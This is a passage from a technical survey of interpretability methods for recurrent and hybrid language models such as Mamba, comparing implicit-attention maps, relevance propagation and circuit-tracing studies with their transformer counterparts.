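Attention scores also give later methods a definite number to explain. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split each score in GPT-2 small into 64 terms using the singular vectors of the head's QK matrix, and found that 20 or fewer terms usually accounted for the score. They then traced the relevant signals back to the earlier heads that had written them, without needing sentences with altered names. They followed only heads that gave more than half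 of their attention to one token. After filtering, 52% of the heads in the resulting graph belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the graph included 69% of that circuit's heads. The full graph also contained active heads that the original study hadn't discussed, including one that attends to the verb. Altering the signals along the traced connections usually changed the model's performance in the expected direction.

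Franco and Crovella's method and QK attribution both start from a score for a particular pair of tokens. Researchers who traced the same task in Mamba had no such score to work from.

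## Attention-like maps computed from recurrent models

After a recurrent layer has run, researchers can compute a substitute for attention weights called implicit attention. The layer's update is linear once its coefficients are fixed, so its output is a weighted sum over the tokens it has read. Researchers can plot those weights as a heat map.

### Unrolling the recurrent state

Start with an empty state and apply hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ three times:

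h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

Every later decay scales what an earlier token wrote. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, multiplied this sum by the readout C and took the factor in front of each input as that token's weight:

wᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ

Suppose the state is a single number, and the layer reads it at the third token with C₃ = 2. The decays are A₂ = 1 and A₃ = 0.8.

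| Token | Write B | Decay after the write | Implicit weight at token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 × 0.8 × 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | none | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |

If the inputs are 4, 7 and 2, the weighted sum is 1.6 × 4 + 0 × 7 + 1 × 2 = 8.4. The recurrence gives the same answer. The state is 4 after the first token, 4 after the second and 4.2 after the third, and the readout doubles it to 8.4.

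Computing a full map requires the coefficients from every token, which the layer discards as it processes the sequence. The map also has an entry for every pair of tokens, so computing it brings back the quadratic growth in compute and memory that recurrent layers avoid.

### How implicit weights differ from softmax weights

The weights don't have to sum to 1, and in the example they sum to 2.6. They can also be negative, since B and C can have either sign. The usual explanation of attention sinks is that a head must distribute a fixed total of attention across the tokens. That explanation doesn't apply here, because a layer can give every token a weight near zero.

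Heat maps are easier to misread when they don't share a common scale. Ali and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled each Mamba map to a fixed range before drawing it. They caution that some prominent columns in these maps had little activity.

The first version of Mamba also produces far more maps than a comparable transformer, because each channel has its own decays and therefore its own map. A small vision model built on Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads. A model with 370 million parameters, 48 layers and a width of 1,024 would produce about 49,000 maps of a single text, according to *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025). Mamba-2 groups its channels into fewer heads. Ali and colleagues averaged over channels to get one map per layer, but averaging lets positive and negative weights cancel.

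The most important difference is that tokens between i and j affect the weight wᵢⱼ. A token in a recurrent layer can erase the influence of everything before it, while a third token in a softmax head can change the weight between two others only by competing for attention. Ali and colleagues used this to show that one simplified Mamba channel can count consecutive ones. If the decay equals the input, each 0 clears the state, so for the input 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the final weights on the first two tokens are zero and the output is 2. They proved that a single softmax head can't do this when its inputs are single numbers.

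A token with zero weight in an implicit map can therefore still affect the output. In the worked example, token 2 has a weight of zero, but its decay determines how much of token 1 survives. If A₂ were 0 instead of 1, the output would fall from 8.4 to 2, and token 2's weight would still be zero. In a softmax head, removing a token with zero weight wouldn't change the other weights. An implicit map therefore can't support the claim that a token was unimportant to a layer, even when the token's weight is exactly zero and the map is exactly right.

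### Layers that erase earlier writes

Gated DeltaNet can remove one stored item and leave others alone. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) writes the update of its predecessor, DeltaNet, in a form that is easy to unroll. With the forgetting factor αₜ that Cerruti and colleagues include for the gated version, it becomes

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Mₜ + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ,  where Mₜ = αₜ(I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ)

The matrix Mₜ shrinks the whole memory and removes part of whatever it holds under the current key. Reading the memory with a query qᵢ then gives a weighted sum of the value vectors, with weights

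wᵢⱼ = βⱼ kⱼᵀ Mⱼ₊₁ … Mᵢ qᵢ

For Kimi Delta Attention, a diagonal matrix of forgetting rates replaces αₜ.

Suppose α and β equal 1 for two tokens. If the tokens have the same key, the second write erases the first, and token 1 has a weight of zero for every later query. If the keys are instead (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the memory returns 0.6v₁ for the new key before the second write, so the layer writes the correction v₂ − 0.6v₁. A query of (0, 1) has no overlap with the first key and an overlap of 0.8 with the second, so the output is 0.8v₂ − 0.48v₁.

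Token 1 has a weight of −0.48 even though its key doesn't match the query at all. The weight is left over from a correction that the layer made when it stored token 2. A reader could easily mistake it for a sign that the layer is looking up token 1 and suppressing it, like the negative heads in GPT-2.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) deals with part of this problem by tracing contributions back through each memory update, to the keys, queries and gates as well as the values. A token can then get credit for changing how much of the memory the layer kept. The method produces one signed score for each input token, so it can support a claim about that token's importance but doesn't show which position a layer read from.

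### Convolution, activation and gating

The unrolled equations cover only the central step of the layer. Before that step, Mamba passes its input through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and the nonlinear function SiLU. After it, Mamba multiplies the output by a gate. In Gated DeltaNet, the queries, keys and values go through a similar convolution, which spans four tokens in Qwen3.5 according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). A column labelled with one token can therefore represent a mixture of four, even in the first layer, where a transformer's labels are still accurate.

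Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, added the missing steps. They wrote each as a matrix and multiplied them together:

full map = gate × implicit weights × activation × convolution

The gate scales a whole row of a channel's map, leaving the relative weights within that row unchanged. But it can switch the channel off, which affects the result when researchers average over channels. The same approach works for Griffin and RWKV, two other recurrent designs. Wolf and colleagues report that the fuller maps gave better explanations than the original maps.

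SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs, so methods must choose how to divide the activation's output among tokens. SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a number σ(z) between 0 and 1. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the input, the output is SiLU(2) = 1.76. Wolf and colleagues keep σ at its value for the combined input, so each token gets 0.88 and the shares add up to the output. Pitorro and Treviso's method, LATIM, applies SiLU to each token's part separately, so each token gets 0.73 and the remaining 0.30 is assigned to neither.

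LATIM also carries each token's share through the gate and the output matrix, which gives a vector for every pair of tokens. One version uses the vector's length, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT. Another, called ALTI, measures how much smaller the layer's output would be without that vector, so it also accounts for direction.

### Tests on images and short texts

Ali and colleagues ran a removal test on image classifiers, similar to Cunningham and Muça Cirone's. They blacked out either the most relevant or the least relevant parts of each picture first, and measured accuracy as the masked share grew from 10% to 90%. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, as a percentage, for a Mamba model and a transformer. A good map gives a low number when the most relevant parts are removed first and a high number when the least relevant parts are removed first.

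| Method | Most relevant first: Mamba | Most relevant first: transformer | Least relevant first: Mamba | Least relevant first: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 17.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Weights combined with gradients | 16.6 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 48.1 |

Mamba's raw maps did better than the transformer's on the first test and worse on the second. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its numbers in both. They also warn that such scores can't show that one model is more explainable than another. In the table, masking the highest-ranked parts did far more damage than masking the lowest-ranked ones, so the maps do contain some information about what the Mamba model uses.

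Mamba's raw and rollout maps also covered the main object in a picture more accurately than the transformer's did. For the raw maps, 67.6% of pixels were correct with Mamba and 59.7% with the transformer. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful, because a faithful map won't match the object's outline if the classifier relies on the background.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, argue that explanations based on implicit attention have the same faults as ordinary attention. Their alternative passes the model's output score back through the layers to the input tokens, keeping the total constant at each step. The simplest version, which multiplies each input by its gradient, doesn't keep the total constant at three places in Mamba: the SiLU function, the recurrent update and the gate, where it counts the score twice.

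They compared the methods by how much more the model's score fell when they removed relevant inputs first than when they removed irrelevant ones first. A larger difference is better.

| Method | Film reviews (Mamba-2.8B) | Images (a vision Mamba) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Input times gradient | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Rollout of implicit attention | 0.45 | 2.43 |
| Implicit attention with gradients | 0.34 | 2.68 |
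| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 4.72 |

Implicit attention performed much better than chance but much worse than MambaLRP. This result fits Bastings and Filippova's argument against using attention to rank words.

MambaLRP's largest gain came from treating the coefficients A, B and C as constants, as implicit attention does. Without that rule, its score on images fell from 4.72 to 0.14. The comparison replaced the rule with an ordinary gradient, which does not preserve the total, so the drop may show only that gradients handle tokens' influence through the coefficients badly. It does not establish that this influence is small.

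Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested MambaLRP on a task where the location of the answer was known. They hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths and three text lengths, and the tokens that MambaLRP ranked highest matched the passkey's position. They note that in more realistic texts, a model might produce the right answer while relying on irrelevant tokens, which accuracy alone wouldn't reveal.

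### Copying, translation and retrieval

Removing inputs tests whether a map finds the tokens that matter to a prediction, but not whether it shows where a particular layer got its information. To test the second, Pitorro and Treviso trained small Mamba models to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. Each copied token should depend on its original, so the correct map has a diagonal band. The table gives average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every correct pair of tokens above every incorrect one.

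| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Implicit attention with gradients | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | not available |
| LATIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 |

For Mamba-2, including the rest of the layer made a large difference. For Mamba-1, even the best map was mediocre, and the gain over raw implicit attention was small.

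The test also favoured clear diagonals. Pitorro and Treviso initialised one layer with a method designed to help Mamba recall tokens as attention does, and they drew the maps from the layer where copying appeared. They counted three neighbouring diagonals as correct because the models had learned to give weight to positions slightly to one side of the original token, so they based the band partly on what they had observed. Wen and colleagues' bracket experiments showed that knowing the right output for a task doesn't establish which internal pattern a model must use.

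Translation provided a more independent standard. On German-to-English sentences with reference alignments, the best layer of a small Mamba-1 model had an alignment error of 0.46 with LATIM and 0.84 with implicit attention. Kobayashi and colleagues reached 0.25 using vector lengths in a transformer, though the models and training differed. MambaLRP, which combines all layers, had an error of 0.50, close to LATIM's result but without the need to choose the best layer. The version of LATIM that combines layers had an error of 0.68, but it had beaten MambaLRP on copying by 0.44 to 0.22, so neither method is consistently better at finding matching tokens.

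A Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters had to retrieve a labelled number from distracting text. It succeeded every time when the text contained only one labelled number, but its accuracy fell to 58% with two and 33% with four. In one failure, the model gave the other labelled number when asked for the one labelled "itchy-obligation". LATIM's map highlighted both numbers, while raw implicit attention highlighted fragments such as "number for" and "mentioned".

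Pitorro and Treviso take this as a sign that the raw map is misleading. They may be right, but their evidence is that LATIM picked out more meaningful strings, which shows only that its map looks more plausible. They didn't alter the highlighted tokens to see whether the answer changed. The fragments could have affected the answer, since a recurrent model might store information about a number at the words around it.

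LATIM's maps did suggest a testable explanation for another failure. The task was to list the three most common made-up words in a passage. One word appeared 68 times, but its first few appearances had much higher scores than the rest. A layer that gives little weight to later repetitions would count them poorly.

The share missing because of the SiLU step seems to matter little for these uses. In a Mamba-2 model, the difference between the real layer output and LATIM's sum averaged 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third. When Pitorro and Treviso trained the model further with the activation removed, the decomposition became exact, but alignment error only went from 0.47 to 0.46 and translation quality barely changed. They didn't compare LATIM with Wolf and colleagues' fuller maps, so it isn't clear how much of LATIM's advantage comes from its vector lengths and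 how much from including the convolution and gate.

### A recall task with a known mechanism

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, had a better standard of comparison, because they first worked out how a layer could solve their task. The input lists pairs of keys and values, such as A 6 B 3 C 7, followed by a key, such as B. The model has to answer with the matching value, 3. They simplified Mamba to a single linear layer without gates or decay and described a solution in three steps:

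1. A convolution over two tokens joins each token to the one before it, so the position of "3" also holds "B".
2. The layer stores "3" in its state, with "B" as the key.
3. At the final "B", the layer uses "B" as its query and reads out "3".

In the ideal version, the implicit weight is 1 on the token that followed the earlier "B" and 0 elsewhere. This matches an induction head's pattern, with the convolution replacing the earlier head. The trained models' maps looked very similar to the ideal ones, with some noise.

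That comparison was visual, but Koren and colleagues had stronger evidence for the mechanism in the trained weights. The learned matrices compared the current token with the stored previous token, did not use the other combinations, and returned only the stored value. When the researchers removed the convolution, recall failed completely. So the implicit map correctly showed where the information came from, but not that the layer had stored "3" under "B".

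The noise is the interference between stored pairs that Cerruti and colleagues describe in memories of fixed size. Koren and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the chance of a correct answer:

p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 log V))

Here N is the state size, D is the width of the model, F is the number of stored facts, V is the vocabulary size, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With N = 16, D = 64, V = 1,024 and 16 facts, the formula gives a 97% chance. Doubling the number of facts reduces it to 81%, and halving the width instead reduces it to 61%. Trained linear models followed the formula closely. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape after the researchers adjusted a constant.

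A heat map could therefore peak clearly on the right token even when the layer's answer is wrong. Each wrong fact may have only a small weight, but the many small contributions add up.

### Information that has merged in the state

A low implicit weight has several possible causes, and they have very different implications for the rest of the text:

- The layer never wrote the token into its state.
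- It wrote the token, but later decay or erasure removed it.
- The token is still in the state, but the current query doesn't retrieve it.

The layer can't use that token again in the first two cases, but in the third it can retrieve the token at the next word. An ordinary attention layer keeps every earlier key and value, so a low weight means only that the head didn't read that position this time. For a recurrent layer, researchers have to look at the factors A, B and C separately to tell the cases apart.

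Large weights are ambiguous too. If two tokens have the same key in a memory that only adds, every query retrieves the sum of their values, in the same proportions. The map divides that sum correctly between the two tokens, but it doesn't show that the layer can't separate them. The toy example from the first section, where the inputs 4 then 2 and 0 then 4 both left a state of 4, is a case of this. An implicit map splits the output as 2 + 2 for the first text and 0 + 4 for the second, but the layer behaves identically for both from then on.

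Examining the state itself may sometimes be more useful. In Koren and colleagues' models, the state looked like random numbers until they projected it back onto the vocabulary, which revealed a table of the stored keys and values. They could do this because the layer was linear and they knew what it had to store.

Researchers can also use implicit weights to plan interventions, which would test the maps more directly than most of the comparisons above. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) sets a single weight to zero to block one token from contributing to another. This is less precise than blocking attention in a transformer. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, found it hard to cut the link between two tokens because the convolution copies part of the blocked token into the positions after it before the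 recurrent step.

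## The same tasks traced in transformers and in Mamba

Researchers have traced how both transformers and Mamba perform three tasks: choosing the indirect object of a sentence, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts. Mamba has no attention patterns to inspect, so comparing how far researchers got in each architecture comes closest to measuring how much the patterns helped.

### Indirect objects in Mamba-370M

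In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers because it was the smallest Mamba that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy. Their sentences had three names and were harder than those in the GPT-2 study. One begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and continues with Lauren and Isaac giving a necklace to someone, so the answer is "Lucas". They found that two-name sentences gave misleading results because the task was too simple.

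They began by searching for important layers. For each sentence, they made a copy with one name changed so that the answer changed too. They then patched the input of one layer at one position from the copy into the original run, and repeated this for every layer and position. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. Deleting each layer's output in turn also had the largest effects at these two layers.

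These tests don't distinguish a layer that moves information between tokens from one that processes each token in place. A Mamba layer can move information by two routes, the short convolution and the recurrent state, which takes its input from the convolution. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore corrupted both routes at once by feeding values from the altered sentence into a layer's convolution. They started with every layer corrupted, then restored layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%.

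Layer 39 was always the first layer restored, and every final set contained layers 39 and 15. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it seems to mostly process tokens in place on these sentences. The method can miss some of the information a layer moves, because a corrupted layer can still move any information that the two sentences share.

To see what layer 39 stores, the researchers compared each token's contribution to the layer's state with the state at later positions. The contributions that lasted came from the token after each name, such as the comma after "Isaac". Either an earlier layer had already moved the names forward one position, or layer 39 did so itself. When the researchers patched the convolution's inputs one offset at a time, the effect came from the input that reads the previous token, so layer 39's own convolution makes the shift.

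They also found that they could edit the stored names by simple addition. For each name in each of the five places where a name occurs, they averaged 50 to 100 of the vectors x that enter the state. They then replaced one name with another:

x′ = x − average(old name) + average(new name)

This changed the model's preferred answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time, which is good evidence that the layer represents names linearly.

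The averages worked when the researchers moved them among the first three positions, but much less well between those and the last two, where names appear for the second time. So the vectors that reach layer 39 seem to differ between a first mention and a repeat. Layer 39's convolution can't produce that difference, because in this model it reaches only two tokens back. Some earlier layer must have carried information from the first mention to the second, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso didn't work out how. They left one candidate, layer 15, for later work.

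GPT-2 has to solve the same problem, and its attention heat maps immediately distinguished the duplicate-token heads from the induction heads. This part of the circuit remained unexplained in Mamba.

The study also doesn't explain how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer. It does show that this output matters mainly at the last position. In a reduced circuit, removing layer 39's connections at all earlier positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

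### Induction without a heat map

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, studied induction in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. They used random sequences of the form A B … A, which the model should continue with B, and narrowed the search in three rounds of path patching:

1. They replaced the recurrent state just before the second A with the state from a sequence in which a different token had followed the first A. Doing this in layer 17 lowered B's score by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As.
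2. They replaced what entered layer 17's state at one position at a time. At the token after B, this lowered B's score by 9.1 to 16.8. At the other positions they tested, the score changed by about 0.5 at most.
3. They replaced the convolution's inputs from A and from B separately. Either change lowered B's score by more than 8, so the convolution had merged both tokens into the position after B.

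They report a weaker effect in layer 20 and describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant. But in their figures, patching layer 12 caused a drop of about 2 when the As were 64 or 128 tokens apart, which is more than patching layer 20 did at those distances. The circuit may have another part that matters in longer texts.

The researchers conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm, which stores B together with the preceding A and retrieves it when A appears again. Their evidence is stronger for storage than for retrieval. Changing the first A stopped the model from producing B, as expected if A acts as a key, but the experiments don't show how the layer compares the second A with what it stored. Koren and colleagues could answer this for their simplified Mamba layer by reading its weights, and QK attribution addresses it in transformers.

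In a transformer, one run on repeated random tokens is enough to identify likely induction heads by their attention patterns. The Mamba search took more experiments but was still short, because the researchers knew which tokens should matter and could test those directly.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report that Mamba needs longer contexts than a transformer before induction appears. They measured the similarity of recurrent states at matching positions and cite the state's growing size as evidence that induction strengthens, but a state can grow without the model getting better at induction. The patching results are more direct evidence. In a model of the same size, they show a large effect from a single earlier A only eight tokens back.

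### Information that arrives one token late

Both circuit studies found that a token's information enters the state one position later. Wang, Ge and colleagues also saw this in a preliminary test on indirect-object sentences, where patching always had its effect at the token right after a name. They call this the "off-by-one" motif and don't know why it forms. The convolution also reads the current token, so the layer could in principle store the information without a delay.

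The delay can mislead anyone reading implicit attention. A map of layer 39 would probably highlight the comma after "Isaac" and the word "and" after "Lucas", and a reader who trusted the labels might dismiss these as attention to function words. A similar shift may explain why Pitorro and Treviso's copying models gave weight to positions slightly to one side of the original token. A position in a transformer can also hold information about another word, as when "Ivory" attended to "a". The displacement varies from case to case in transformers, but in Mamba it was regular enough that researchers could correct for it once they knew about it.

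### Matching features across architectures

Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of model represent. They trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba-130M and on Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training dataset. They recorded every feature's activations on a million tokens of web text, then found each Pythia feature's best match in Mamba:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

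Here vᵢ lists the activations of Pythia feature i, and vⱼ those of Mamba feature j. The average best correlation was 0.74. Two comparisons show how high it could reasonably have been. Matching Pythia with a copy trained from a different random seed gave 0.76, and matching two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. By this measure, changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. Matching features also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's sixth layer usually had its match around Mamba's twelfth.

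The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers as Pythia, and so twice as many candidate features from which to take the maximum. The average also depends heavily on simple features. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word prefix, which any model with the same tokenizer is likely to represent. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even between the two Pythia models, so the lower scores aren't specific to Mamba.

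Mohan and colleagues got very different results when they compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 small. They report an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and say that just 5% of features transfer between the architectures. Their paper doesn't define these scores, which makes the figures hard to use. They also compared models with different training data, and their autoencoders had 230 hidden units, against 24,576 in the Pythia study. Their results are therefore weak grounds for rejecting the matches found in that study. The distinction between activation and function is still useful, because two features can be active on the same tokens but affect later layers differently, and correlations between activations can't rule that out.

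### Recalling facts

Researchers used attention differently to study factual recall. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". The subject is "Beats Music", and the other words express the relation. The study used about 1,200 prompts each for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

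Their main method, *attention knockout*, blocked attention from the last token to a chosen group of tokens in every head across several consecutive layers. Blocking the relation words lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers.

They then projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary to see what information it held. In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were related to the subject, according to an automatic measure based on Wikipedia. Removing the outputs of early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88% in GPT-2, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Finally, they looked for where the answer reached the prompt's last token. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the answer was the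 top-scoring token in the output of at least one attention layer.

Together, these results suggest that early MLP layers add facts about the subject, information about the relation then reaches the last token, and attention extracts the fact that fits the relation. Geva and colleagues could sometimes identify the last step from the weights. In 30.2% of the cases where an attention layer extracted the answer in GPT-2, they found a head whose OV circuit linked the subject to that answer.

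The researchers blocked all the heads in a range of layers, whether or not those heads attended to the subject, and none of these steps required reading an attention heat map. They used attention weights to switch off connections between tokens. Recurrent models lack a connection that can be cut this cleanly.

Because Mamba's convolution interferes with such cuts, Sen Sharma and colleagues used a blunter method in Mamba-2.8B. They replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average, which hid the token from *all* later tokens in that layer. Hiding the relation words in early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%. The damage from hiding the subject peaked twice, in early layers and in layers 43 to 48. The order resembles the one in GPT-2, but the method can't show whether the information went straight to the last token or through other tokens.

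Activation patching gave a clearer result. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced "Michael Jordan" with "Pelé" in a prompt to Mamba, then restored single vectors from the original run. This had strong effects at the subject's last token in early-middle layers and at the prompt's last token in late layers. They found the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B, but Pythia's MLP outputs mattered only at the subject's last token, which separates storing facts from moving them, while no component of Mamba was as specialised.

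Endy and colleagues, in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut connections between pairs of tokens anyway, by setting the implicit weights to zero over nine layers at a time. They tested 672 facts that all their main models knew. Blocking the subject from the last token did the most consistent damage in both architectures, in layers somewhat past the middle. Other results differed:

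- GPT-2 relied on relation words in very early layers, and Mamba in later ones.
- GPT-2 depended strongly on the first token, where its attention sink is, and Mamba didn't.
- In Mamba-1, blocking the last token from itself in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been.

They cannot explain the last result, which is a reason to be cautious about the method. If cutting a connection can make the model almost certain of the right answer, the cut may be doing something other than removing information.

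The off-by-one shift may also make it harder to separate the effects of subject and relation. If Mamba stores "Music" at the next position, the information enters the state at "is", which counts as a relation word. Some of Mamba's apparent late dependence on relation words could then be dependence on the subject. The convolution also makes null results ambiguous, because blocking a position has little effect if its neighbours carry the same information.

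Endy and colleagues found a useful clue in Mamba that transformers lack. Each Mamba channel has learned parameters that influence how quickly it forgets. Blocking the slowest-forgetting third of the channels at the subject did almost as much damage as blocking them all, while blocking the fastest-forgetting third did very little. So researchers can use the weights to guess which channels carry information over long distances before running any text.

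### What replaced the patterns

| Task | Use of attention in the transformer | Replacement in Mamba | Result in the transformer | Result in Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Heat maps showed where important heads read and how some heads redirect others | Patching by layer and position, corrupting routes between tokens, patching the convolution by offset | 26 heads in seven classes, many with tested roles | One central layer, how it receives and represents names, and where its output matters, but not how the model detects repeats |
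| Induction | Patterns on repeated tokens identified the heads | Three rounds of path patching | A two-step circuit and, in some cases, the features that match | The layer and position that store the pair, but not how the second A finds it |
| Factual recall | Researchers blocked attention weights without needing to read them | Hiding a token from all later ones, or zeroing implicit weights | Three steps, with some facts readable from individual heads | Similar locations and order, but not what information moves |

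Researchers located the important layers and positions in Mamba for all three tasks. They made less progress in explaining how one position's content determines what the model retrieves from another. Attention heat maps don't show this in transformers either, but they narrow the search to a particular head and pair of tokens. Transformer attention is also divided into heads, so the GPT-2 study had 144 separate units to classify. Without this division, the Mamba study may have treated several mechanisms in layer 39 as one.

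Tools that don't rely on attention transfer more easily to recurrent models. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of them on Mamba and RWKV: steering a model by adding a vector to its residual stream, reading predictions from intermediate layers, and detecting knowledge of the right answer in models trained to give wrong ones. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe all three as transferring to Mamba. Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted new facts into Mamba by changing a single weight matrix, as others had done in transformers. Researchers can use these tools to see what a model represents or to change it, but not to trace which earlier token supplied the information.

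### Why the comparison is not a clean measurement

The circuit studies used Mamba models with 130 million and 370 million parameters, and the largest Mamba model in the factual-recall studies had about 7 billion. Patching every layer and position is practical in small models with prompts of about 20 tokens, but the compute needed rises quickly with longer texts and deeper models, so the gap between transformers and Mamba could be wider in large models. It could also be narrower, because heat maps of the middle layers in Claude 3.5 Haiku were often hard to interpret.

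GPT-2 also wasn't trained on the dataset that Pythia and Mamba share, so a difference between GPT-2 and Mamba may not come from the architecture. Endy and colleagues partly addressed this by adding Llama 3 and Mistral. Like GPT-2, both relied on information from the subject, and nearly all the versions tested depended on the first token. They don't list early use of relation words among the traits the transformers share.

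Researchers have also studied transformers far more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, notes that interpretability methods have developed mainly on transformers, and lists questions that earlier work hadn't addressed, including how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes through them. Some of the detail may be missing for Mamba only because nobody has done the work. The description of the GPT-2 circuit also had gaps at first, and later researchers had to correct what it said about the position signal.

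Another bias favours Mamba, because transformer studies, often using attention patterns, had already supplied the tasks, the test sentences and a good idea of the answer. Researchers searching for induction went straight to A, B and their neighbours because they knew which algorithm they were looking for. A fairer test would use a task that nobody had traced in either architecture.

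## Hybrid models: what the remaining attention layers reveal

Large recurrent models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 keep some attention layers, so researchers can still read some attention heat maps. How much those maps reveal depends on how much of the model's work happens in the attention layers. When a hybrid retrieves a fact from its prompt, the attention layers do most of the retrieval. But recurrent layers help determine which fact is retrieved, and in some hybrids they also retrieve facts themselves.

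### Retrieval with attention switched off

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) ran needle-in-a-haystack tests on three hybrids: Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma. When they zeroed the output of every attention head while the model wrote its answer, all three scored 0%. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, a technique meant to help recurrent models, made no difference.

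They then kept a few heads in each layer, choosing the ones whose attention had the lowest entropy:

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ

Attention entropy is 0 when a head attends only to one token, and 10 bits when it attends equally to 1,024 tokens. About 15% of the heads, or 5 of the 32 in each of Jamba's attention layers, were enough for near-perfect retrieval.

This is only weak evidence that sharp attention patterns identify the heads that retrieve. Michalak and Abreu didn't compare the heads they selected with randomly chosen ones, and an idle head that attends only to an attention sink also has very low entropy. On GLUE, a set of general language tasks, Jamba scored 2.8 points lower with the selected heads than with no attention. Michalak and Abreu suspect that their rule sometimes removes the wrong heads.

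A more direct test changed the attention weights themselves. The smaller RecurrentGemma scored 50.3% on the needle tests, partly because its attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens and some prompts were twice that long. The researchers changed the weights only while the model wrote its answer:

| Change to the attention weights | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| Keep only the weights on the needle | 85.7% |
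| Remove the weights on the needle | 3.7% |
| Keep only the needle, with equal weights on its tokens | 3.7% |

The model therefore needed to attend to the needle and to weight its tokens unequally, since equal weights would blend them together. When it began its answer, the attention weights peaked on the exact token it had to write next, as they do in the retrieval heads of ordinary transformers.

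Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, found that the same kind of routing can break during later training. After they fine-tuned hybrids on written-out solutions to mathematics problems, one model's score on a needle test with 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. They then restored the pre-fine-tuning values of only W_Q and W_K, the matrices in each attention layer that determine where the heads attend. In a smaller model, this raised the score on another needle test from 65.4% to 76.4% without any change to the fine-tuned recurrent layers.

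### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Retrieval can take two steps, which a hybrid may perform in different kinds of layer. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, which a model must answer with a letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary transformer, they found a *gather head* that collects the content of each answer option at the line break that ends it. In the next layer, an *aggregate head* compares these line breaks and attends most to the one after the correct option.

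To test the two heads, they cut the model down to its first 18 layers and left only one head in each of the last two. This small model still scored 66% on MMLU. Disabling either head reduced the score to about 25%, the same as guessing, while scores on tests of general knowledge stayed at 39%. The pruning also removed other heads that might have compensated, so the full model would probably lose less.

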